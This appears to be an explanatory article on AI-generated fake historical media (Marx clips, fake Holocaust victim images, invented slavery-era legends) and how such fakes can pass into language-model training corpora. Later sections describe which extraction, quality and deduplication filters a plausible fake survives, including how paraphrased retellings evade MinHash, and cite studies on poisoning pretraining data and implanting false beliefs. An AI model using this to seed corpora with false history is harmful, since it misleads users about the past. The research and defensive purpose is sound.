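# Fabricated historical media in the training data of future AI models

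## Fabricated records of the past, and how a model learns from text

Karl Marx died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers showed their cinematograph to the public in Paris, so no film of him exists. Clips on social media nonetheless show him lecturing on surplus value and commodity fetishism. Roland Meyer, who studies digital image culture in Zurich, describes them in inside-it.ch's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026). The people behind the account openly credit "AI magic" in its description, and the lectures largely follow Marx's published work.

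The clips are fabricated historical media, meaning recently made images, film, sound or documents that people present as, or could easily mistake for, records of an earlier time. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, sound or text from patterns in existing ones, has made such items cheap to make and often convincing. *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet* (Novak, 2026) describes a generated video of "1990s" schoolchildren that looks authentic unless the viewer inspects it closely. Many of these items end up on the public web, where AI developers also gather most of the text that language models learn from. A fake published this year can therefore affect what a later model presents as history. Whether it does depends on a series of steps, some of which researchers understand much better than others.

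### Kinds of fabricated record

The definition turns on how people can take an item and leaves aside what its maker intended, so it covers some quite innocent things.

In an open re-enactment the maker admits that the item is new, as with the Marx clips. This category includes scientific reconstructions. DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026) gives the example of an AI image of a victim of the Vesuvius eruption, which archaeologists at Pompeii presented as a reconstruction. The admission is usually in a description or a platform's label rather than in the file itself, so it gets lost when someone copies the file elsewhere. The maker of a clip of the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism had called it "a dramatized synthesis in her voice", but it spread so widely that Full Fact checked it in *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026).

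Restored and animated originals start from a genuine record, but repair can be hard to distinguish from invention. One YouTube video that DW examined animates Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of the flag-raising on Iwo Jima, adding details and viewpoints that nobody documented. Ava DuVernay used AI to animate archival photographs of Black Americans for the documentary *14th*. According to Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026), she defended the choice on the ground that the film fabricates no person. That is a fair point about the people, but the animation still adds blinks and smiles that are not in the photographs.

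A mistaken caption can create a false record from an existing picture. Someone may attach the wrong year or place to an authentic photograph, or repost a re-enactment without its label, so that the fabricated part is the text. This kind of fabrication matters more than it may seem to for a model that learns only from text, because the model receives only the words around a picture.

In deliberate forgery, the kind most people think of first, the maker wants to deceive viewers, or at least profits when they are deceived. Meyer's inside-it.ch column gives the example of commercial accounts that mass-distribute supposed scenes from Nazi concentration camps as clickbait.

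The intent behind a fabrication matters less for training than for blame, because a corpus contains the item and the words around it but no record of the motive.

### Why the past is a special case

False claims about the past are often harder to correct than false claims about things people can check again. If a thousand web pages give the wrong boiling point for ethanol, anyone with a thermometer can test it, and chemists will keep publishing the right figure. Nobody can observe the events of 1883 again, and although archaeologists make new finds and laboratories can date old objects, they can only study what has survived. For most events that is very little, so our knowledge depends on the surviving records, and a convincing fake appears to be another one of them.

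Living memory is of little help either. Niusha Shafiabady, a computational intelligence expert quoted in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, by the Australian news agency AAP, points out that people today did not witness many of the events in human history. Fakes also seem to cluster where the record is thinnest. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours black-and-white photographs, observes in The Globe Post (2024) that the fakes often show events that predate photography or were poorly documented. Readers and training corpora have the least evidence against fakes of such events. A large part of Meyer's complaint is that a gap in the archive is itself evidence. Historians can ask why no picture exists, but a plausible fake removes the reason to ask.

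The historian Abe Gibson doesn't find this alarming. He notes that people also feared the printing press and photography would destroy historical evidence, and they were wrong both times. Historians can investigate where a video came from and vouch for physical archives. I think the precedent is reassuring for historians, who have the time and training to trace an item to its source.

 The precedent says less about language models, because nothing in their basic training corresponds to tracing a source.

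### From web pages to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to guess what comes next in a stretch of text. The weights start close to random, and developers adjust them by running the model over a pretraining corpus, the large body of text, often with images and sound, from which it first learns. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, lists web pages, code, digitised books, academic papers and encyclopedias as the usual contents. Web pages make up the largest share, supplying 85.3% of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens whose makers released it in full.

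Those pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that collects public web pages automatically. Its collection holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

A model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. It typically has a fixed list of 50,000 to 200,000 of them. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

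Facts get into the weights as a by-product of this. Suppose that the words "Film footage of Karl Marx" occur 100 times in a corpus, and that "does" (as in "does not exist") follows 90 times and "shows" 10 times. The total penalty at that point is

−90 log p(does) − 10 log p(shows)

and it is lowest when the model gives "does" a probability of 0.9 and "shows" 0.1. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the general result: a model that could represent any function at all would minimise its loss by copying the corpus's own frequencies. Truth does not enter the calculation. Ten sentences by people whom a clip has fooled count for as much as ten sentences by historians.

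Real models depart from this ideal. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a research family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with the frequencies in their training corpus. On a sample balanced by length and frequency, the match was almost perfect for 20% of the items, while a long tail of others differed widely. A useful model has to depart from the ideal somewhat, because strings of twenty or more tokens seldom recur in a corpus and users type sentences that occur nowhere in it. A model also uses the same weights for many related contexts, so it can learn a claim in one wording and repeat it in another. The frequency calculation therefore indicates the direction in which fakes shift a model, but it is a poor guide to the size of the shift.

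Models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in the training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tested models with 172 to 432 million weights, which got 77% to 84% of facts right when those facts appeared at least 1,024 times, and under 20% of the rarer ones. These models are tiny by present standards, and larger ones store more facts. But a great many historical events are covered on only a few pages.

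Pretraining is the longest of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an openly released model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training then used example responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good results.

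Post-training shapes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. Before post-training, a model treats a question as text to continue, and may well continue it with another question. Training on example conversations makes it answer, and training on human preferences makes the answers that people favour more likely. Preference training can suppress some falsehoods, but it works only as well as the people or programs judging the answers, and few annotators could tell a real account of a minor strike in 1891 from an invented one.

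A corpus also has an end date, the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. Developers can extend a model's knowledge by training it further on newly gathered text, which researchers call continual pretraining. Alternatively, the system can look pages up while answering, which is called retrieval. The model writes a search request, and other software runs it and adds the results to the model's input alongside the question.

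Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A fake page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it, and it stops affecting them when it disappears from the results. A claim learned in training stays in the weights after the page is gone, and the model has no stored web address to give a reader who wants to check it. Many assistants combine recall and retrieval, so one wrong answer about Marx is weak evidence of a contaminated corpus. Researchers have to switch off the search tool to find out whether the error comes from the weights.

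### What researchers measure as belief

Researchers often write that a model "believes" something. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) mean that the model behaves as if it does, and they make no claim about consciousness. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses consistency across paraphrases as a measure of belief, since a model that dates Marx's death to 1883 under one wording and to 1895 under another can't be said to believe either date. Model belief, in this sense, is a measurable tendency to prefer one factual claim over its rival across differently worded questions.

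Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, turn the preference into a number. They pair each question with a true answer and a plausible false one (the First World War ended in 1918, or in 1922) and compute

log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p(answer | question) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, given the question. A positive result means that the model prefers the truth, and a negative one that it prefers the falsehood.

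Suppose a model is asked whether anyone ever filmed Karl Marx, and it gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.15. The difference in natural logarithms is log(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39. If further training on pages that treat fabricated clips of him as real footage moves these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.50, the difference becomes log(0.20/0.50), or about −0.92. "Yes" is now the more likely answer, though the model would still answer "no" about one time in five if it sampled from these probabilities.

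The measure depends only on a ratio, so probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001 also give 1.39, even though the model would almost never produce either answer. Churina and colleagues also classify the model's written answers as correct, false or ambiguous. They ask each question in ten formats, including fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and a negated true-or-false statement, which guards against mistaking a habit of saying "yes" for a belief.

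Answer length can also distort the result. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, and each extra token tends to lower it. A true answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 scores −1.61, below a false answer of one token with probability 0.30, which scores −1.20. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) divides each score by the number of tokens, which would raise the true answer to −0.80 and leave the false one at −1.20. Churina and colleagues use the plain sum, but few of their answers are longer than one token, so the choice probably matters little there.

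A preference between two short answers is a weak test of belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also require that the model use the claim in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and show internal activity that resembles its activity for true statements. A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. One of their models, trained on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

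### From publication to republication

A fabricated record reaches a model's answers after it is published, captured for training data and kept through filtering, and the model learns from it. The record may return to the web if those answers are republished. The Marx clips can illustrate this route, though nobody has traced them along it.

Suppose someone publishes a clip on a social media platform. Common Crawl may well not capture it there, because it does not include pages that require a login, as much of social media does. But if a blogger mistakes the clip for real footage and writes a paragraph about it on a public page, a crawler can collect that page. Filtering then removes duplicates, stray page code and unwanted material. Churina and colleagues argue that current filters target spam and toxic language and are not built to catch plausible claims that contradict established facts.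 A calmly written paragraph about early film would probably pass these filters.

Training on the paragraph shifts the model's weights a little, in competition with every other sentence about Marx and the origins of cinema. When a user later asks about early film, the model may repeat the claim. If it does, and the user pastes the answer into an essay or a web page, the claim is published again. A later crawl can collect the new page as one more piece of writing about Marx, even if the page doesn't include the clip or mention "AI magic".

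## What fakes of the past are in circulation

Journalists, fact-checkers and archivists have documented many fakes of the past on the platforms where people first post them. Most of these fakes are pictures.

### Photographs

The museum at Auschwitz has long posted authentic photographs of victims on social media, with names and a few facts about each life. On 23 May 2025 it warned of Facebook posts with AI-generated images of victims, according to The Peninsula's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* (2025). A page called "90's History" copied the museum's names, dates and biographical facts and put invented faces beside them. The museum called the faces "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized" in a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025).

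Other pages invented biographical details as well as faces. Israeli journalists found that the names in such posts often belonged to real victims in the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but that the birth dates, places and circumstances of death were fictional. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* gives examples of added details that hardly anyone could check, such as "he played chess with his grandfather". Sometimes the victim is invented too. One viral picture of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle supposedly shows Hannelore Kaufmann of Berlin, said to have died at Auschwitz at 13. Digital Journal reported in January 2026 that no record of her exists. A model trained only on text could still learn the supposed victim's name, city and death from such a post.

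Some of the people depicted in these fakes are still alive and can object. For *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers (2026) asked Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, about a post with his name, a boy's portrait and a short biography. The boy was not Kraus. The biography had the wrong birthplace and birth year, and wrongly placed him in Auschwitz. He never reached the camp because his family's train had to change course after a bridge was bombed. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. Olga Horak, another survivor in the posts, died in 2024, but her grandson said the young woman in the picture was not her.

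In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the Holocaust pictures to creators in Pakistan who work together to earn money from Facebook. Some history pages posted more than 50 times a day, and the fake camp scenes drew tens of thousands of likes and shares. One account posted apparent evidence of 1.2 billion views in four months across all its subjects. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, had told the museum the posts broke none of its policies. After the BBC's questions, Meta removed several pages and groups for spam, impersonation and page trading, but still held that the pictures themselves were within its rules.

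In an open letter published on 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives asked social media platforms to label all AI-generated content, provide a way to report distorted history as misinformation, and stop paying accounts that spread it (Arolsen Archives, *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*). The German government backed them, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*. The signatories are also concerned about users' growing doubts about genuine pictures. Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz museum's spokesperson, told the BBC that people had started commenting under the museum's posts that the photographs were AI-generated. These comments are also false claims about the past, and image detectors won't find them.

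AAP's fact-checkers have examined fakes on many other subjects, relying heavily on surviving evidence. *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation* (Williams, 2025) compares a supposed picture of Anne Frank at her desk in 1941 with genuine photographs of her from that year, and finds little resemblance. A picture of Prince Philip meeting Princess Elizabeth in 1939 fails the same comparison, because it shows him balding at 18. Another fake shows an Anzac soldier carrying a wounded Turkish soldier at Gallipoli in 1915. *AI fakes distort Australia's past* (Driver, 2025) cites the historian Peter Stanley, who pointed out that the helmet was introduced only after the campaign. In a picture of the racehorse Phar Lap, the boy in the saddle wears Velcro shoes, more than two decades too early.

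Stanley doesn't expect such slips to last. He fears skilful fakes presented as "previously unseen" photographs of contested events, such as the massacres at Coniston and Banka Island. If no genuine photograph of an event survives, a fact-checker has nothing to compare the fake with.

Another of Driver's cases is a picture of a triple-decker train that someone posted for April Fool's Day. The caption dated the train's first journey to 1 April 1952 and its failure to six months later. Other accounts reposted the picture at other times of year, when it looked like ordinary railway history and the date in the caption was the only remaining clue that it was a joke.

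### Video and sound

In July 2026 DW examined a film of Pompeii before, during and after the eruption of AD 79, and supposed surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. TikTok labelled the Pompeii film as AI-generated. The Chernobyl clip, on X, had no watermark, but users identified it as fake in a note attached to the post, and the misspelt caption "Momemnt of Explosion" is further evidence. Roland Meyer told DW that the danger depends on the period. He said viewers know that pictures of ancient Rome are fictional, but a large volume of fakes depicting the Nazi era could displace authentic documents. The Chernobyl clip is closer to the Nazi-era case, because a security camera at a power station in 1986 is believable.

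Some fabrications consist mainly of a story, with pictures added. *The AI Myth of Solomon Fairfax, the Grim Reaper of Charleston* (2026), by the editor of Scalawag magazine, investigates a man who supposedly spent four years in the 1850s taking revenge on slaveholders. The editor found no trace of Fairfax before September 2025, when the story seems to have started on a YouTube channel called Liturgy of Fear. Two videos of the legend have more than a million views each, and many commenters believed it. The channel's other titles follow a formula. In one, Lazarus burns nine masters alive in North Carolina, and in another, Big Jacob crushes the windpipes of nine more. Videos about real people also contain inventions. One claims to reveal what the abolitionist Harriet Tubman did in years missing from the record, and shows a woman who looks nothing like her.

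*AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes a wider group of accounts that promise a lost story about slavery or its aftermath and then make one up. Many viewers learned too little Black history at school to notice that the stories are false. Greene names few of these accounts and competes with them for readers, so the one story that Scalawag traced is better evidence.

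Most of the fabricated sound in these cases is narration. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes channels such as Sleepless Historian, where a synthetic British voice talks about the past for hours to people who want to fall asleep. One video has 2.3 million views. Pete Kelly, who researches and narrates his own history videos, objects that the generated ones repeat whatever is online, accurate or not. A three-hour video narrated at 150 words a minute has a script of about 27,000 words. Counterfeits of old recordings, such as radio broadcasts or speeches, are much rarer among the documented cases. The closest example is the clip of Hannah Arendt lecturing in a synthetic version of her voice.

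Professional film-makers also use these tools. Matthew Miele's documentary *Vincent Price: What Keeps Us Alive* shows genuine clips of the actor inside AI-generated theatres and adds generated hometowns and beaches, which annoyed the critic who wrote The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026). *Wenn die historische Wahrheit egal ist* (Warkus, 2026) discusses a generated tavern scene, set in Boston in 1773, from a history series by the German public broadcaster ZDF. It also mentions generated footage of Silke Maier-Witt, a member of the West German militant group Red Army Faction. A reader replied that producers used to shoot such scenes with underpaid amateur actors and that the change makes no difference. But a generated clip of Maier-Witt can pass for archive film, whereas an actor playing her is visibly somebody else.

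### Documents and archive references

Well-documented cases of AI-forged letters or reports are also scarce, but archivists do encounter many references to documents that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs heavily used research archives, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. The warning dates from December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

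The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and some of these cite nonexistent unique primary documents. Sarah Falls of the library told Vergano that staff have much more trouble ruling out a one-of-a-kind document. A letter may sit in one box in one building, without the many catalogue entries a published book has. A failed search doesn't prove that the document doesn't exist because, as the Red Cross points out, the citation may be incomplete or another institution may hold it. A false reference can therefore support a false story for some time before anyone can rule it out.

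### Why people make them

Advertising income is the best-documented motive, and creators can pursue it without holding any view about the past. Facebook pays selected creators for content that attracts views and reactions. In CP24's *Incredibly offensive Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), Martin Degeling of the research group AI Forensics links the Holocaust trend to this incentive. He says creators have to keep changing topics to get emotional responses, and the Holocaust seemed to be the latest one. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani creator, told the BBC that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month, that a view from the West was worth about eight times one from Asia, and that history reliably brings traffic. He makes no Holocaust pictures himself, and at first did not know what the word meant. The BBC also saw a video lesson in which a creator asks a chatbot for historical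 events to use, and the Holocaust is one of the answers.

The sleep videos presumably serve both to entertain and to earn money, so those motives are hard to separate. There is less evidence that people make fakes as propaganda. The German memorials write that some people use such content to dilute historical facts, swap the roles of victims and perpetrators or spread revisionist stories, but they name no particular campaign in their letter. Reporters who traced the Holocaust pages to their operators mostly found people trying to earn money. That isn't strong evidence against propaganda, because propagandists have more reason to hide.

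Other makers want to fill gaps in the record. Meyer calls this a "deceptive promise". The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW that every scene someone visualises excludes other interpretations that could be just as true.

The motive for making fakes probably affects what ends up on the web. Accounts that earn money from clicks try out many stories, so their fakes needn't agree with one another, whereas a propagandist would want consistent fakes.

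### Fakes that support one another

In *On the Horizon* (2022), Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, describes how someone could build a "compositional deepfake", a set of fakes that together tell one false story around real events. Suppose a factory burns down and a minister resigns three months later. A forger could make a memo and a phone recording, both dated between the two events, that make the fire appear to have caused the resignation. The forger could then stage another event to complete the story, watch how the public reacts, and add or change fakes as needed. Horvitz calls the result a synthetic history, and he worries that it could explain events more persuasively than the truth does, because its makers can fit it to what an audience already believes.

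The forger can also place several versions on obscure websites in advance, then promote the one that suits later events and delete the rest. Horvitz gives a real precedent for planting a claim early, though it involved no AI. In November 2021 a Russian television series on YouTube included the false claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited the claim as a known finding "from last year". The claim did date from the previous year, but an early date only shows that a claim existed by then, not whether it was true.

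A synthetic history would defeat the method AAP used on the Anne Frank picture, because each fake could serve as the "genuine" item that confirms the others. But Horvitz was making a forecast, and none of the AI fakes described above is known to be part of such a plan. The closest match is by one person who worked without generative AI and, as far as anyone knows, had no political aim.

Between 2012 and 2022, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who called herself Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles about medieval and later Russian history, much of it invented. She had started in 2010 by embellishing the life of Heshen, a Qing dynasty official. She could not read Russian or English fluently, so she ran sources through translation software and made up what she could not understand. Later articles filled gaps in earlier ones. Many of the articles were about a silver mine at Kashin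 and the dealings of the princes of Tver with the dukes of Moscow. The longest was nearly the length of a novel. It described three 17th-century Tatar uprisings that never happened and included a map she had drawn.

Some of the citations in Zhemao's Wikipedia articles were half true. Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia exists, for example, but the Chinese translation she cited does not. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and a Russian husband, and used at least four other accounts to agree with her. Wikipedia's editors normally check that an article has proper sources and is not plagiarised, but they seldom check whether an obscure source in another language supports the text. They made her article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people a "featured article", a mark of quality, and translated versions appeared in the English, Arabic and Russian editions.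 Early in 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award.

The novelist Yifan uncovered the hoax while researching a book. He liked the article on the Kashin mine, which detailed soil composition and refining methods, but noticed that such articles were much shorter on the Russian Wikipedia or missing from it. A citation for medieval mining technique led to a paper on modern automated mining. Russian speakers he consulted found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. He published his findings in June 2022. Zhemao apologised the same month, quoting a saying that defending one lie takes more lies, and volunteers deleted most of the articles.

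A large and consistent false history went undetected for ten years on one of the most widely used reference sites, and was discovered months before ChatGPT appeared. Any corpus that included Chinese Wikipedia text from those years could have contained it. Generative AI has mainly reduced the time needed to fabricate history. Zhemao took a decade, while Greene estimates that an account can now generate a week of history posts in an afternoon.

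### How much of the web is machine-written

Case reports can't show how common fakes are, because fact-checkers choose what to check. The best available measurement is broader and covers any text that a language model has written or revised. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl collections made between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

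Software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that AI wrote. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, and the true share of AI pages is *θ*, then

flagged share = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), and therefore *θ* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the detector flags 27% of pages, with *s* at 72% and *f* at 4.5%, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 33%. This is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more pages than it wrongly flags. With a higher *f*, the true share can be lower than the flagged share.

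Visokay and colleagues estimated *f* from the 30 crawls made before January 2022, when so little AI text existed that they could treat every flag as an error. For their main detector, *f* was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language, so the raw counts could be very misleading. They estimated *s* from texts of known origin. Their full model combines two detectors, lets the error rates vary with the kind of page, and includes the uncertainty about those rates in the final figures.

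As a check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 the main detector had flagged, so the main detector's flags on early pages look like errors. The figures for other languages are less reliable, because the main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test set, and that set covers few of the languages on the web.

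AI text is spread unevenly across websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the roughly 900 highest-ranked sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses and 29.5% on .com.

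These figures don't measure how much text is false. The 24% includes pages where a business had a chatbot tidy its price list or a historian used one to correct her grammar. It leaves out false claims that people wrote themselves, which would include all of Zhemao's articles and a sincere blog post about film footage of Marx. Visokay and colleagues also don't divide pages by subject, so it is unknown how much of the AI text concerns history and how much of that is wrong.

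The nearest figure for history comes from social media. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) collected the top 30 TikTok results for several hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland on two days in June 2025. Two people judged each video without seeing its labels, largely leaving aside synthetic voices. For "#history" and its translations, between 18% and 40% of results contained AI imagery, depending on the country and the day, more than for any other topic they tested. Across all topics, about half of the AI videos had no label. Some of the history videos illustrated real events, so these shares don't measure falsehood either. They also can't be multiplied by the 24% to estimate how much fake history is on the web, because they cover videos in one platform's search results, while the 24% covers pages of text on every subject.

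## How an item passes from the web into a training corpus

A document that a crawler collects has a small chance of becoming training text. The best-documented case is Dolma 3, the corpus for the openly released Olmo 3 models. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl collections, and their final mix used text from 3.15 billion of them, or about one in 80. A distinct page had a better chance of being included, because many of the discarded documents were repeated captures of the same pages.

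The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Olmo 3. Nobody can read that much text, so software selects what to keep, usually based only on the page itself.

### From crawl to plain text

Common Crawl saves each page as the website's server sends it, without running scripts, so it misses text that a script would add later. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would have filled. A platform's "AI-generated" label could be missing for the same reason, though this is an inference from how the crawler works.

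Common Crawl keeps its old collections, so if a publisher takes down a fake in June, the copy crawled in May is still available to anyone building a corpus. Many websites block crawlers or charge for access. If an archive does this and a content farm doesn't, a corpus may include the farm's account of an event but not the archive's.

A saved page includes menus, cookie notices and computer code as well as prose, so the next step is to extract the main text. One long-standing tool, jusText, relies on stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Running prose is full of them and menus have few, so a passage without them is probably not part of an article. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists jusText among the tools still in use. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, reports that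 the developers rejected this text because it still contained menus and other leftovers.

Extraction tools keep or discard text based on its form and position. They could keep the story from an openly labelled re-enactment but discard the label along with the menus, because a notice such as "AI-generated re-enactment" contains no stop words and often sits in a badge or footer.

### Rules, language and quality scores

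Ettinger and colleagues next used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too few letters. The rules also removed pages with heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases. A classifier then identified the language of each remaining page, and only English pages were kept. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

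A clearly written English blog post that mistakenly describes a generated clip of Karl Marx as real footage breaks none of these rules. A Turkish version would fail the language filter for Dolma 3, but it could pass the one for *MoganBert-TR*, whose developers use very similar steps to keep Turkish pages. The rules will remove some fakes by accident, such as those on a spam site that repeats the same phrases on every page, but they will remove accurate pages with the same faults just as readily.

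The next filter scores pages for "quality", a term that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes is not well defined. Developers usually choose a reference collection that they consider good and train a classifier to recognise documents that resemble it, so the score does not directly measure accuracy.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for its GPT-3 model. The reference collection consisted of books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the contrasting examples were random Common Crawl pages. The filter is a logistic regression, which means that it computes

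P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on measure how often particular words and short phrases occur in the document. Training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the constant b. Changing the year of Marx's death on a page from 1883 to 1893 would change the page's score only by the difference between the weights for phrases containing those numbers. The weights depend on how common the phrases are in the reference collection compared with ordinary web pages.

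Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the scores followed accuracy anyway. They ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). The ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate article, but a filter that detected falsehood should have separated the two groups at least somewhat.

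Style had a clearer effect. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. If something similar holds for writing about the past, a long, impersonal retelling would tend to score higher than a witness's short account.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier for Dolma 3 on different examples: answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, much of which AI had written. Such a classifier may well favour the patient, explanatory style of chatbots. That would matter more today than it did for Dolma 3, whose web pages date from 2024 or earlier, because about a quarter of pages now contain AI text, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate.

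The score also affects how often a page appears in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic by quality. They dropped the lowest-ranked pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A fluent fake could therefore be repeated more often than an accurate but clumsily written page on the same topic.

Developers do have one indirect check on truth. They often choose between filters by training small models on the filtered text and testing them, and some of the tests measure factual knowledge. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for example, compares classifiers by training a model with a billion weights on 103 billion tokens of the text each one selects. A filter that let in many errors about well-known facts should do badly in such a comparison. But the tests are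 unlikely to include questions about silver mining in medieval Kashin, so Zhemao's inventions would hardly affect the result.

### Copies and retellings

The same text often appears on the web many times, and developers remove the extra copies because a model gains little from training on them. Ettinger and colleagues started with exact copies. Their software computed a hash for each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different if even one character differs. Removing the exact copies eliminated 67% of the documents that had passed the earlier filters.

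Near-copies need a more tolerant comparison. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of all five-word sequences in one document and B is the same for another, then

J(A, B) = number of sequences in both / number of sequences in either

The sentence "Newly found footage shows Karl Marx lecturing to workers in London in 1881" has thirteen words and therefore nine five-word sequences. If someone changes "Newly" to "Recently", eight of the nine stay the same. The two versions contain ten distinct sequences in total, so J is 8/10, or 0.8. Another writer might say "A film camera recorded Karl Marx in 1881 as he spoke to London workers." This claim is almost the same, but the sentence shares no five-word sequence with the original, so J is 0.

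Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The software turns each sequence into a number with a hash function and records the lowest number for the document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number is equal to J. For *MoganBert-TR*, the developers repeat this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as a possible match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

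1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

or about 92% when J is 0.8 and 5% when J is 0.5. It is zero for the retelling.

MinHash removed another 23% of the documents in Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues then searched the remaining documents for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) and deleted the repeats, keeping at least one occurrence of each. Altogether, removing duplicates cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

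Deduplication protects a corpus against mass copying. If a thousand sites repost the same article about Solomon Fairfax, the imaginary avenger of Charleston, the corpus may end up with a single copy. But all thousand versions can stay if people or chatbots each tell his story in their own words.

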